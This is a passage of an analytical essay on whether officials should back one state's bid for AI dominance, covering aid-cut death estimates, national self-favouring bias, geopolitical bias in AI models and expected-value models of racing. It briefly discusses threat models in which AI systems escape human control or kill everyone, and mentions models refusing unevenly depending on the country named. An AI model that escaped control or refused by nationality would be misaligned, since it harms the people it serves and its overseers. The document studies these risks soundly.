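| Center for Global Development, using new commitments | US health and humanitarian aid | 0.67 to 1.6 million a year |
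| Nichols, July 2026 | USAID | 781,343 in one year |

The figure of 14 million is probably much too high. The same study credits USAID with preventing almost 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. Reason calculates that this would be 58% of all the deaths that falling death rates prevented worldwide, even after allowing for an ageing population. It also points out that the 2026 study, from the same institutions, attributed fewer deaths to cuts by all major donors combined than the earlier one did to USAID's cuts alone.

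The Center for Global Development's method is easier to check. It assumes that American health aid saved one life per $3,457, and humanitarian aid one per $17,837. Spending on health fell by $3.1 billion compared with 2024, and humanitarian spending by $1.9 billion, which gives an estimate of about a million deaths. Using 2023 as the baseline halves the estimate. The method doesn't account for any effort to protect the most useful programmes or replace the lost money.

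At one point 3.7 million people had lost PEPFAR-supported HIV treatment, 2.9 million of them in South Africa, according to the Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs*. By the end of September 2025, coverage had recovered almost everywhere, partly because other governments stepped in. The Center now thinks HIV deaths were probably far below the 200,000 a year its method had implied. Kates and colleagues found 20.3 million people on treatment, compared with 20.4 million a year earlier. But 41% fewer people were starting preventive drugs, so some of the harm may appear later as new infections.

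We may never know how many people died because of the cuts. Clinics that had treated almost 442,000 people stopped reporting, according to Health Policy Watch's *The HIV deaths nobody can count*, and a model may count the missing reports as deaths. Many of the workers who recorded deaths also lost their jobs because of the cuts. The US government insists that nobody has died, but Associated Press reporters documented deaths linked to the cuts in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia, according to ABC News. A toll in the hundreds of thousands for 2025 seems more likely than zero or several million.

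American regulators typically value preventing one death at home at more than $10 million, about 2,900 times the Center's figure of $3,457. An official who believed that figure and still cut average health programmes to save money would be valuing a foreigner's life at less than 1/2,900 of an American's. That is close to the 1/2,000 that Kopczuk and colleagues found for the poorest countries. But Trump and other critics called the agency wasteful, so they may have thought the cuts would lead to far fewer deaths. They were also only part of the government. Congress provided $4.633 billion for HIV assistance when the administration had asked for $2.9 billion, though the administration has been slow to spend it, according to Health Policy Watch.

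### From past dominance to control through AI

The people in these cases usually had some source of help besides the dominant power. About 200,000 Hungarians escaped to the West after 1956, Leopold's critics could appeal to foreign governments, and South Africa could pay for some of its own HIV treatment. A state with one-power control could close off all these routes, so foreigners would probably fare worse under it than the record suggests. Such a state might use less terror, since a ruler who can't be overthrown has less need to frighten people. But Lytton's government in India was fairly secure in 1877, and many of its subjects still died, mostly of neglect.

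Past empires also needed workers. Leopold's agents maimed people because they wanted rubber and had no machines to collect it. If AI and robots did the work, a dominant state would have little reason to enslave anyone, but also less reason to keep foreigners healthy or skilled. Settlers in California wanted land more than Native American labour, and between 1848 and 1870, disease, hunger and killing reduced the native population from about 150,000 to 30,000. Ending the need for labour would therefore remove one motive for cruelty, but it could make things worse for people whose land or resources the leading state wants.

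Fear of the Soviet Union led the United States both to rebuild Europe and to overthrow foreign governments. As that threat disappeared, the share of American income going to aid roughly halved between 1990 and 1998, though PEPFAR, the American HIV/AIDS program, later reversed part of the decline. On this evidence, a power without rivals would probably interfere less in other countries to protect its security and give less aid to gain influence, so its treatment of foreigners would depend more on what its leaders and voters happened to value.

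Those values have improved in some ways. Few people now defend slavery or colonial conquest, and a government that let millions of its subjects starve would face protests at home. American approval of Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb fell from 85% in 1945 to 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. When the Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether the bombings were justified, 35% said yes, 31% said no and a third were unsure. These changes are a reason to expect better treatment than the Congolese received. But most of the Americans Sagan and Valentino surveyed still chose the bomb when American soldiers were at risk.

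Greater wealth should also help. In Bostrom and colleagues' example of a very rich state, 0.1% of GDP would be enough, and the United States still gave roughly that share in 2025, after the cuts. A leading state would therefore not need to be more generous than today's least generous large donor, provided that its economy grew enormously and the money reached everyone. Every later government would also have to keep giving, and in 2025 a new American president cut aid by more than half in less than a year.

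## Why nations overrate their own benevolence

Many officials of past empires believed they were helping the people they ruled. Officials who expect their own country to use transformative AI for everyone's good may be just as sincere. The case for backing the most benevolent power requires them to estimate *w* for their own state and compare it with their rivals'. They are badly placed to do this fairly, because they want their own state to rank higher and know much more about its good deeds than about anyone else's. An American official probably learned about the Marshall Plan at school and may never have heard of the coup in Guatemala.

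### Judging the same act by who did it

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American university students about actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken. The students judged the same actions more favorably when their own country had taken them. Such actions were easy to find, since both countries tested hydrogen bombs and put missiles within range of the other.

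*A factor-analytic study of the double standard* (Oskamp and Hartry, 1968) examined the attitudes of 320 college freshmen towards 50 such actions, using factor analysis to find groups of answers that tend to go together. Warlike and hostile acts formed a similar group for both countries, but the three smaller groups hardly overlapped, so the students sorted the other acts differently depending on which country had done them.

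Decades later, *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* reported a double standard among both American and French-Canadian students who answered updated questionnaires. Patriotism can't fully explain this, because the French Canadians were judging two foreign powers. They may have favoured an ally, or had reasons to trust one government more than the other.

People can have good reason to judge the same act differently when different countries do it. A new missile base is more alarming if its owner has recently invaded a neighbour, and students in the 1960s knew that the Soviet Union had invaded Hungary in 1956. The experiments show that a country's name changed people's judgements, but not how much of the change was unjustified.

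### Claiming too much of the credit

*We Made History* (Zaromb et al., 2018) asked 6,185 students in 35 countries how much their country had contributed to world history, from 0 to 100%. The average answer ranged from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia, and was 30% in the United States. The 35 national averages added up to 1,156%.

That total overstates the students' vanity. erikgahner.dk's *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* points out that the question was vague, that students could not answer "don't know", and that people are bad at estimating percentages. A student who answers 40% may mean "quite a lot", and might give Brazil 40% too. There is also no correct figure to compare the answers with. Americans make similar claims about their home states. Even in a survey that reminded people there are 50 states, Virginians credited their state with 41% of American history,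 and the states' figures added up to 907%.

Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) avoid some of these problems in *Competing national memories of World War II*, a survey of 1,338 people from eight former Allied and three former Axis countries. People from the Allied countries first estimated their own country's share of responsibility for the victory. Then everyone divided 100% of the responsibility among the eight Allies and "other countries", which let the researchers compare each country's claim with the share outsiders gave it.

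| Country | Own people, asked about it alone | Own people, dividing 100% among the Allies | People from the other ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (for the Soviet Union) | 75% | 64% | 20% |
| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |
| New Zealand | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The eight Allies' first claims added up to 309%, and their second claims to 191%. Germans, Japanese and Italians also overclaimed, together taking credit for 140% of the Axis war effort. Americans gave their country 37%, while outsiders doing the same task gave it 27%. Confusion about percentages might explain the 309% total, but it can't easily explain that gap.

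The outsiders may have been wrong, though. About 1.1 million Soviet soldiers died in the Battle of Stalingrad alone, compared with 416,800 Americans in the whole war, yet outsiders gave the United States more credit than the Soviet Union. Roediger and colleagues suspect that American films and novels influenced the outsiders, and call the Russian view "understandable". Although the Russians made the largest claim of all, they may have been closer to the truth about their own country than the outsiders were.

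### Feeling morally superior

A country can exaggerate its importance without thinking itself kind. The best evidence about moral self-regard concerns individuals. For *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) recruited 308 people online and analysed the answers of 270. Participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and rated how desirable each trait was. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own honesty 5.9 on average and the average person's 4.4.

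Some of this gap is reasonable. We know strangers less well than ourselves, so our guesses about them should stay nearer the middle of the scale. But almost everyone in the study described themselves as honest, so a typical participant should have expected others to be honest too. Tappin and McKay used the similarity between people's self-ratings to work out how large a gap they could justify. They found that 90% of participants inflated their moral traits by more than that, compared with 81% for traits such as competence and determination and 50% for traits such as warmth.

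Nobody in the study rated a government, so we can't assume that 90% of officials overrate their state by a similar amount. Tappin and McKay also mention that a low opinion of strangers may be useful, since trusting a cheat can do more harm than distrusting an honest person. An official may likewise be wise to prepare for the worst from a rival state. But her reasons for thinking poorly of the rival would then be unrelated to how it would treat Kenyans, so she shouldn't use that opinion to decide which of the two states Kenyans should prefer.

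### How much a country's opinion of itself is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people call their state the most benevolent 90% of the time when it is and 70% of the time when it is not. Someone who starts with even odds and hears them say so should raise her estimate to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%.

She has learned very little, because she would probably have heard the same thing anyway. If five powers had been equally likely to be the most benevolent, her estimate would have risen only from 20% to 24%. If only two states are candidates and both peoples make the claim with these error rates, the claims cancel out and her estimate returns to 50%.

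Self-criticism is more informative. If the people deny that their state is the most benevolent, her estimate of the chance that it is should fall from 50% to 25%, because they are three times as likely to deny it when the denial is true as when it is false.

With error rates like these, one official's high opinion of their own state would justify 56% confidence that it is good. If ten officials had judged independently and all agreed, the estimate would rise to about 93%. But ten officials who went to the same schools and read the same briefings may provide hardly more evidence than one, so they can easily count the same opinion several times. In the earlier comparison of one ruler with many, where the average power had a 50% chance of being good and there was no risk of war, a bid for sole control made sense only if officials were at least 71% sure that their own state was good.

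### What foreigners think

Foreigners don't share a country's pride in itself, although they have prejudices of their own. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, carried out between February and May 2026. China was more popular than the United States in most of these countries, and the United States was more popular in only six.

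Pew also asked a question that comes close to measuring *w*. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 57% said that China takes the interests of countries like theirs into account when making international decisions, and 42% said so of the United States. A median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China. In Kenya, 73% thought China considers the interests of countries like theirs. The United States was still rated better on respecting its own people's freedoms, by 39% to 26% across the 36 countries, but this lead has shrunk. In Sweden, the share who think the US government respects those freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%.

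Two other surveys put China ahead of the United States. In Gallup polls from more than 130 countries in 2025, median approval was 36% for China's leadership, 31% for America's and 48% for Germany's (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*). In 45% of countries, more people disapproved than approved of both China and the United States. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the 2026 Democracy Perception Index, which rates countries from −100% to +100%, gave China +7% and the United States −16%, down from +22% two years earlier.

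These results count against the idea that the rest of the world wants either power to lead it. They are also some evidence of how each power behaves, because people in Kenya or Mexico may know things about a foreign power's mines, loans and soldiers that its own citizens never hear. And if people have an interest in choosing who has power over them, their dislike of a would-be leader is a drawback of its rule even if they have misjudged it.

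But popularity is a seriously flawed measure of benevolence. Russia scored −11% in the Democracy Perception Index, ahead of the United States, while fighting a war of conquest in Ukraine. Opinion also changes faster than a state's values are likely to. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Canadians with a favourable view of China rose from 14% to 44%, while favourable views of the United States fell from 57% to 33%. Tariffs and threats against allies may have given Canadians good reasons to think worse of the United States, but they less obviously justify a better opinion of China.

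Some respondents are also judging a country by how much they benefit from it. Silver, Schulman and colleagues (2026) found in *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* that views of China tend to be more favourable in poorer countries, with a correlation of −0.50 between favourability and GDP per head. China lends heavily to several of these countries and has offered African exporters zero tariffs, partly to compete with the Trump administration. Loans and open markets help people whatever the motive, but China may stop offering them when the rivalry ends.

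Distance may also matter, since several peoples favour the power that is further away. Canadians and Mexicans prefer China, while Indians, Japanese, Filipinos and South Koreans prefer the United States. Pakistan, Thailand and Indonesia don't fit this pattern. Where it holds, one reason may be that people think worst of the power that can most easily hurt them, and a power with worldwide control could hurt anyone.

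An impartialist would also object that medians across countries give Singapore as much influence as India, which has more than 200 times as many people. In India, 45% viewed the United States favourably and 23% viewed China favourably.

### When the biased side is right

A biased belief can still be true. The American aid programme PEPFAR saved just as many lives whether a proud American or a grateful Kenyan describes it. When we learn that someone is biased, we should give her opinion less weight and look for other evidence, but we shouldn't infer that the opposite is true. A British official in 1940 might have noticed that every nation thinks well of itself and concluded that he had no reason to prefer a British victory to a German one. That would have been a terrible mistake, and he could have avoided it by looking at what the German government was doing in Poland.

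Another reply is that a regime can look better than it is when its citizens cannot publish evidence against it. Suppose that journalists in a free country expose 80% of their government's abuses, while those in a dictatorship expose 10%. If the free country's government commits 10 abuses and the dictatorship commits 40, the public will hear of eight in the free country and four in the dictatorship. Anyone who compares the published cases will think the dictatorship is the better government. This could affect opinion in third countries, and it certainly affects what citizens believe about their own country. Democracy Without Borders warns that in countries with restricted media, favourable answers to the Democracy Perception Index may reflect state-controlled information.

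So an American who discounts China's good reputation may have a sound reason, and a Chinese official who can't read the evidence against his government has an extra reason to distrust his own confidence. But the correction depends on a guess about what share of abuses is exposed. If the dictatorship's exposure rate is 40% instead of 10%, the four published abuses imply a total of 10, the same as in the free country. A person who wants her own state to lead will be tempted to choose the lower rate. She should look for evidence that people can gather without the regime's permission, such as satellite images, exiles' accounts and the state's conduct abroad, and apply the same standards of proof to both sides.

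Critics of their own country can also overcorrect. Someone who condemns her government 90% of the time when it behaves badly and 70% of the time when it behaves well is no more informative than the patriot in the earlier example. If good and bad behavior seemed equally likely beforehand, her condemnation should raise the probability of bad behavior only to 56%. Dissidents sometimes suffer greatly for what they say, which is evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right. The most useful witness has sometimes praised her country and sometimes condemned it, for reasons that others can check.

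### Checks on biased judgement

Officials can use a check based on Oskamp's method. Before judging a rival's action, they can ask whether they would say the same if their own country had done it. In a stricter version, one team rewrites a list of American and Chinese actions without the names, and a second team rates them. A rater might read that "a state stationed troops in a smaller country after that country's government asked for protection" and score how much weight the state gave to the smaller country's people.

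Removing names works badly for famous events such as an atomic bombing, which assessors will probably recognise anyway. It may also remove facts that ought to count, such as whether the invitation came from an elected government or one that the stronger state had installed. Whoever rewrites the cases should therefore keep such facts and describe them the same way for both sides. Changing some dates and places can also test whether assessors are rating the act or their guess about who did it.

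Officials can also estimate benevolence for every candidate, not just their own state. When Roediger and colleagues made people divide the credit among the Allies, average claims for their own country fell from 40% to 25%. Part of this drop occurred because the shares had to add up to 100%, and the Russians' claims hardly changed. A reminder alone may have no effect. In *Collective Narcissism* (2018), a study of Americans' claims about their home states, asking people about US history beforehand did not lower their estimates. Officials should therefore have to write down a value of *w* for each rival alongside the one for their own country, with evidence for each rival's value.

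A different approach is to ask neutral states. Gallup classed 30% of countries as having no clear lean towards either the United States or China, so there are many to ask. But many of their governments depend on one or both powers for trade or weapons, and might fear punishment for an honest answer. A secret ballot would reduce that fear but leave the dependence in place. The question should also be about dominance, rather than whether people like China or the United States. Pollsters could ask which power would treat their country better if nobody could stop it, and whether they would accept dominance by either.

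Suppose such a panel favours a state 80% of the time when that state is the most benevolent and 20% of the time when it is not. A verdict in the state's favour would then raise a 50% prior to 80%, a much larger shift than the citizens' own opinion produced. These error rates are also invented, and nobody has tested such a panel. Its main advantage is that its members would probably make different errors from the officials who want to lead.

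### AI systems as judges

Although AI systems have no citizenship, current models also respond to a country's name when they judge policies. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) ran an experiment similar to Oskamp's on four models. Each model rated two policies from 0 to 100, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Only the foreign power that supported the policy varied in the text. In some runs, the model also had to justify its score.

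| Model | US support, score only | Chinese support, score only | US support, with reasons | Chinese support, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Three American models gave the policies lower scores when China supported them. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, did the same when it had to give reasons, but otherwise showed no bias for or against any sponsor. Chupilkin ran each combination only ten times, and notes that some distrust of a sponsor may be justified. Still, a user who asked for an assessment of the policy would not know how much the sponsor had affected the score.

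Models from several regions also treat countries in conflict unevenly. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven American, European and Chinese models on 5,600 pairs of scenarios in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and victim. It scored how differently a model treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. All seven models scored higher, by 0.5 to 2.1 points, for countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than for fictional or uncontested ones. Some models refused to answer, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

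AI models don't simply favour the country where they were developed. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), every model chose China as the more uncooperative country more often than an unbiased baseline would in six of eight comparisons, and nearly always favoured the United Kingdom. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) used United Nations voting data and found that the preferences of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were further from those of the United States than from those of any other permanent member of the Security Council, while DeepSeek's were closest to France's.

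*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else. The models were more likely to help foreigners take power from Americans than the reverse, and there was no sign that this depended on where the developer was based. The effect was modest, with the odds of a refusal about 16% lower when the American was the target. So a model can rate China's motives as less trustworthy in one test and refuse least often when Americans are the target in another, and a government could choose whichever test favours it.

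A nation could also choose how to train the AI that judges its conduct. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model answers users. They gave the models descriptions of incidents between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China. Afterwards, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country, though with only seven models, this could be chance. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French.

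Newer models may be more or less biased than these, so anyone who wants to use an AI as a judge should test it by swapping the countries' names in the exact question at issue, and should repeat the test in several languages and with models from several countries. A verdict that changes with the names is weak evidence about benevolence unless the model can cite a relevant fact about one of the countries.

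A more modest use of AI, checking officials' assessments for double standards, looks more promising. Abboud and colleagues used another AI model to score whether each pair of answers treated the two countries alike, and its scores changed little when they hid the countries' names. Officials could give such a model their assessments of an American action and a similar Chinese one, with the countries' names removed, and ask whether they had applied the same standard to both.

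## Weighing extinction risk against the values of the leading state

A race for transformative AI could end in a nuclear war, or in AI systems that escape human control and kill everyone. Even a perfectly fair comparison of two states' benevolence leaves out the risk that nobody survives. An official who counts everyone equally therefore also has to decide how much extra risk of such a catastrophe she may accept to give the more benevolent state a better chance of leading.

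### Risk and value in one formula

Let *r* be the probability that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future to AI, and let *q* be the expected value of the future if neither happens. On a scale where extinction and loss of control are worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1, the expected value of a policy is

(1 − *r*) × *q*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are equally likely to lead and that *r* is 10%. A future led by one's own state would be worth 0.5. Racing would raise that state's chance of leading to 70%, but it would also raise *r*. If a rival-led future would be worth only 0.05, *q* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275 without racing and 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365 with racing. Holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.275 = 0.2475, and racing is worth more as long as *r* stays below about 32%. If a rival-led future would be worth 0.4, racing hardly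 improves *q*, and the limit falls to about 14%.

| Value of a rival-led future | *q* without racing | *q* with racing | Highest *r* at which racing is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.365 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

The limit on added risk depends on the ratio between the values of the two futures, so it would be the same if both were worth half as much. Officials who think a rival-led future would be a tenth as good as their own may accept 22 extra percentage points of risk, while those who think it would be four fifths as good may accept fewer than four. This makes people's tendency to overrate their own state very dangerous. If an official values her own state's future at 0.5 and patriotism lowers her estimate of the rival-led future from 0.4 to 0.05, she will accept nearly six times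 as much added risk.

The example also assumes that racing raises a state's chance of leading. If the rival responds by racing just as hard, each state's chance stays at 50%, so no extra risk is worth taking. There may also be better options than holding back, such as a joint project. If a joint project led to a future worth 0.4 at the original 10% risk, its expected value would be 0.36, compared with 0.33 for racing even if racing added no risk.

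### Surviving and flourishing

The two parts of the formula correspond to what MacAskill (2025) calls *Surviving* and *Flourishing* in *Better Futures*. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do. For illustration, he supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving but that the future would then be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making sure that any surviving future is as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

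In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom had given longtermists a reason to put survival first. He argued that because civilisation could last for billions of years and spread through space, delaying its expansion would be far less bad than losing it. He calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Anyone who thinks that all such outcomes are about equally good should care a great deal about *r* and very little about which state leads.

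MacAskill disagrees mainly with that last assumption, because a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still miss most of what was possible. Bostrom's maxipok rule might still count a rival's everlasting dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, since he includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if people survive. But the rule gives no weight to the difference between a mediocre future and an excellent one, and by MacAskill's estimates that difference accounts for most of the value at stake.

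The figure of 36 compares solving two whole problems, so it doesn't show that racing is 36 times as important as safety. Replacing one leading state with another would solve only a small part of the second problem. If an American-led future would be worth 0.1 and a Chinese-led one 0.08, both would miss at least nine tenths of the possible value, and the limit on *r* would again be about 14%. MacAskill also points out that many people already work to stop an authoritarian country from winning, so an extra person or dollar may do more good on a neglected problem, such as the rights of digital minds.

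Risk and value may not be independent either. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to 95%, and our estimate of Flourishing should fall from 10% to 1.9%. He uses the example to show that work on survival may be less valuable than it seems.

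The same correlation weakens the case for racing. Governments that would accept a 32% risk of extinction to beat each other probably don't govern well in other respects, and the winner will have spent years putting speed and secrecy first. If this lowers the value of the winner's future from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example where a rival-led future is worth 0.05, the highest acceptable risk falls from 32% to 16%.

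### People alive today

Someone who counts only people alive today would measure *q* differently. Most people would rather live under a bad foreign government than die, so a future led by a rival state would still be worth much to them. If that future were worth 0.7 and one led by their own state 0.9, racing would raise *q* from 0.8 to 0.84, and the limit would be about 14%. MacAskill agrees that special obligations to present people generally favour work on survival.

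Even officials who put their own country first have a strong reason to avoid large risks. Using American regulators' figure of about $10 million per death prevented, MacAskill calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. By the same method, each percentage point of added risk costs them about $34 trillion, roughly what their economy produces in a year. Raising the risk of extinction from 10% to 32% would mean about 1.8 billion more expected deaths. About 96% of those would be outside the United States, among people who would not have been asked whether they preferred that gamble to Chinese leadership.

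People alive today have less reason to accept delay, however. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the population. If AI could soon prevent most deaths, a year's delay would benefit people alive today only if it cut extinction risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points. A longtermist who accepts Bostrom's calculation would wait millions of years for the same reduction. So concern for people alive today is a reason both to avoid a reckless race and to oppose a very long pause.

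### Futures worse than extinction

MacAskill assumes in his calculations that the average surviving future is better than extinction. Some futures might be worse, for instance if a ruler used AI to torture enemies indefinitely or created vast numbers of suffering digital minds. If a rival-led future were worth −0.2 in the first example, racing would be better than holding back at any extinction risk up to 53%. At −0.5, a rival-led future would be as bad as a future led by one's own state would be good. Holding back would have an expected value of zero, so racing would be better at any risk short of certain extinction.

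This reasoning resembles the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind.

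Compton had a good reason even if Nazi rule would have been worse than he supposed, because tyrannies have ended before, whereas extinction is permanent. This argument is weaker if AI might let a tyranny last forever. But an official who predicts that a rival's rule would be both permanent and worse than death holds a position that encourages her to exaggerate on both points.

Racing could also make terrible futures more likely. MacAskill notes in a footnote that worlds with a high extinction risk plausibly also have a greater risk of threats and astronomical suffering. People who give suffering much more weight than happiness may therefore have the strongest reason to avoid a race, since it could lead to the outcomes they most fear, no matter who wins. He tentatively estimates that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones, but he still expects most of the opportunity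 to come from making good futures better.

### How racing raises the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early mathematical model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build AI first, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and a less careful winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Teams take more risks when they are hostile to each other, and they can also take more when they know how close their rivals are. Adding more teams can increase the danger too.

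The model is now mostly of historical interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a catastrophe in the model is never worse than total defeat by a rival, so a team with a bitter enemy has little reason to slow down. Safety work also doesn't always slow a team down, since teaching an AI system to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

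Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the dominance doctrine is correct and a lead in AI will become decisive, then ask what else would be true. A nuclear-armed rival that accepted the doctrine would see the leading programme as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the programme finished. Hiding the programme would be very hard because it would need so much electricity, hardware and staff. Instead of attacking, the rival might keep up by stealing the models, but then the leader would have no decisive advantage.

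Such an advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, or rivals would have time to catch up. People are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves fast, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one that arrives weeks later. Even if people kept control, victory would make a coup at home easier. Racing could therefore lower both the chance of survival and the value of victory.

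So an official can't assume an enormous prize when estimating *q* and a mild reaction when estimating *r*. Someone who doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage can expect less danger from racing, but also less benefit. The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is that a rival may recognise the danger too late to attack. They reply that a rival so unaware would not be racing, so the United States would lose its usual reason to race. This reply answers officials who race from fear, but not those who want dominance for its own sake.

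Rendall and colleagues also describe more ordinary routes to disaster. A race could lead governments to give AI a role in nuclear decisions, which would leave people less time to think. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. China also claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither government would lightly attack a nuclear power over computer research. Rendall and colleagues think that could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

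A nuclear war might kill a billion people without ending humanity. A longtermist who looks only at *r* would largely miss this danger, although the war could also damage the institutions that *q* depends on. Someone concerned with people alive today would give those deaths full weight.

Loss of control is the third danger in Rendall and colleagues' title, after losing the race and starting a war. Competitors have less time for safety research and more reason to keep problems secret. If several of them disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. A 2020 survey found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects had any prospect of success, so their number matters less than the attitudes of the people running the leading ones.

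Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and think that American talk of a race could provoke one. China's latest five-year plan calls for a dominant position in technology, but that is compatible with wanting AI mainly for factories and services. If China is not racing, the United States may already have a 70% chance of leading. If racing would raise this to 80%, and a rival-led future is worth 0.05, the highest acceptable risk would be about 20% instead of 32%, even before counting the chance that China responds by starting to race.

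### When both states would hold back

Many advocates of racing accept that it is dangerous but think restraint is impossible, because each state would gain by racing while the other paused. This would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whether or not the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

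Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and pausing alone 0. A state should pause if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50%. So the more a state values mutual restraint, the less confident it needs to be that the other will pause.

States may also fear defeat as much as extinction. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it goes ahead.

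An impartial official can use the same figures and reach a different decision. If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building the system brings a 10% chance of catastrophe. Leaving aside any benefits of American success, she should therefore hold back if she thinks Chinese dominance is less than about 44% as bad as extinction.

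Roussel and colleagues modeled the choice between racing and pausing as a game between two states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, between 0 and 1 if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if the winner loses control. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses puts safety first, which removes this danger but makes it more likely to lose.

We can use their formulas to find when restraint is rational for two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing. If the states are fairly certain how much capability superintelligence requires, both race whenever *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect. If the states are less certain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that racing will bring victory.

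*C* compares the harm of a catastrophe with the gap between winning and losing, so it depends on how bad each state thinks the other's rule would be. If a state values its own future at 0.5 and a rival-led one at 0.05, *C* is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.1, and the state will race. If it values the rival-led future at 0.4 instead, *C* is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the state will pause if it trusts the rival to pause too. In the version with less uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable only if each government believes that the other's future would be worth at least about 61% as much as its own. Propaganda that portrays a rival as wicked can therefore help cause a race even if it contains no false claims about AI.

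The model depends on the generous assumptions that pausing brings no risk of catastrophe, each state chooses only once, and the race ends as soon as somebody wins. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for extinction was about 5%, but 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. The surveys did not cover how much a race would add to the risk.

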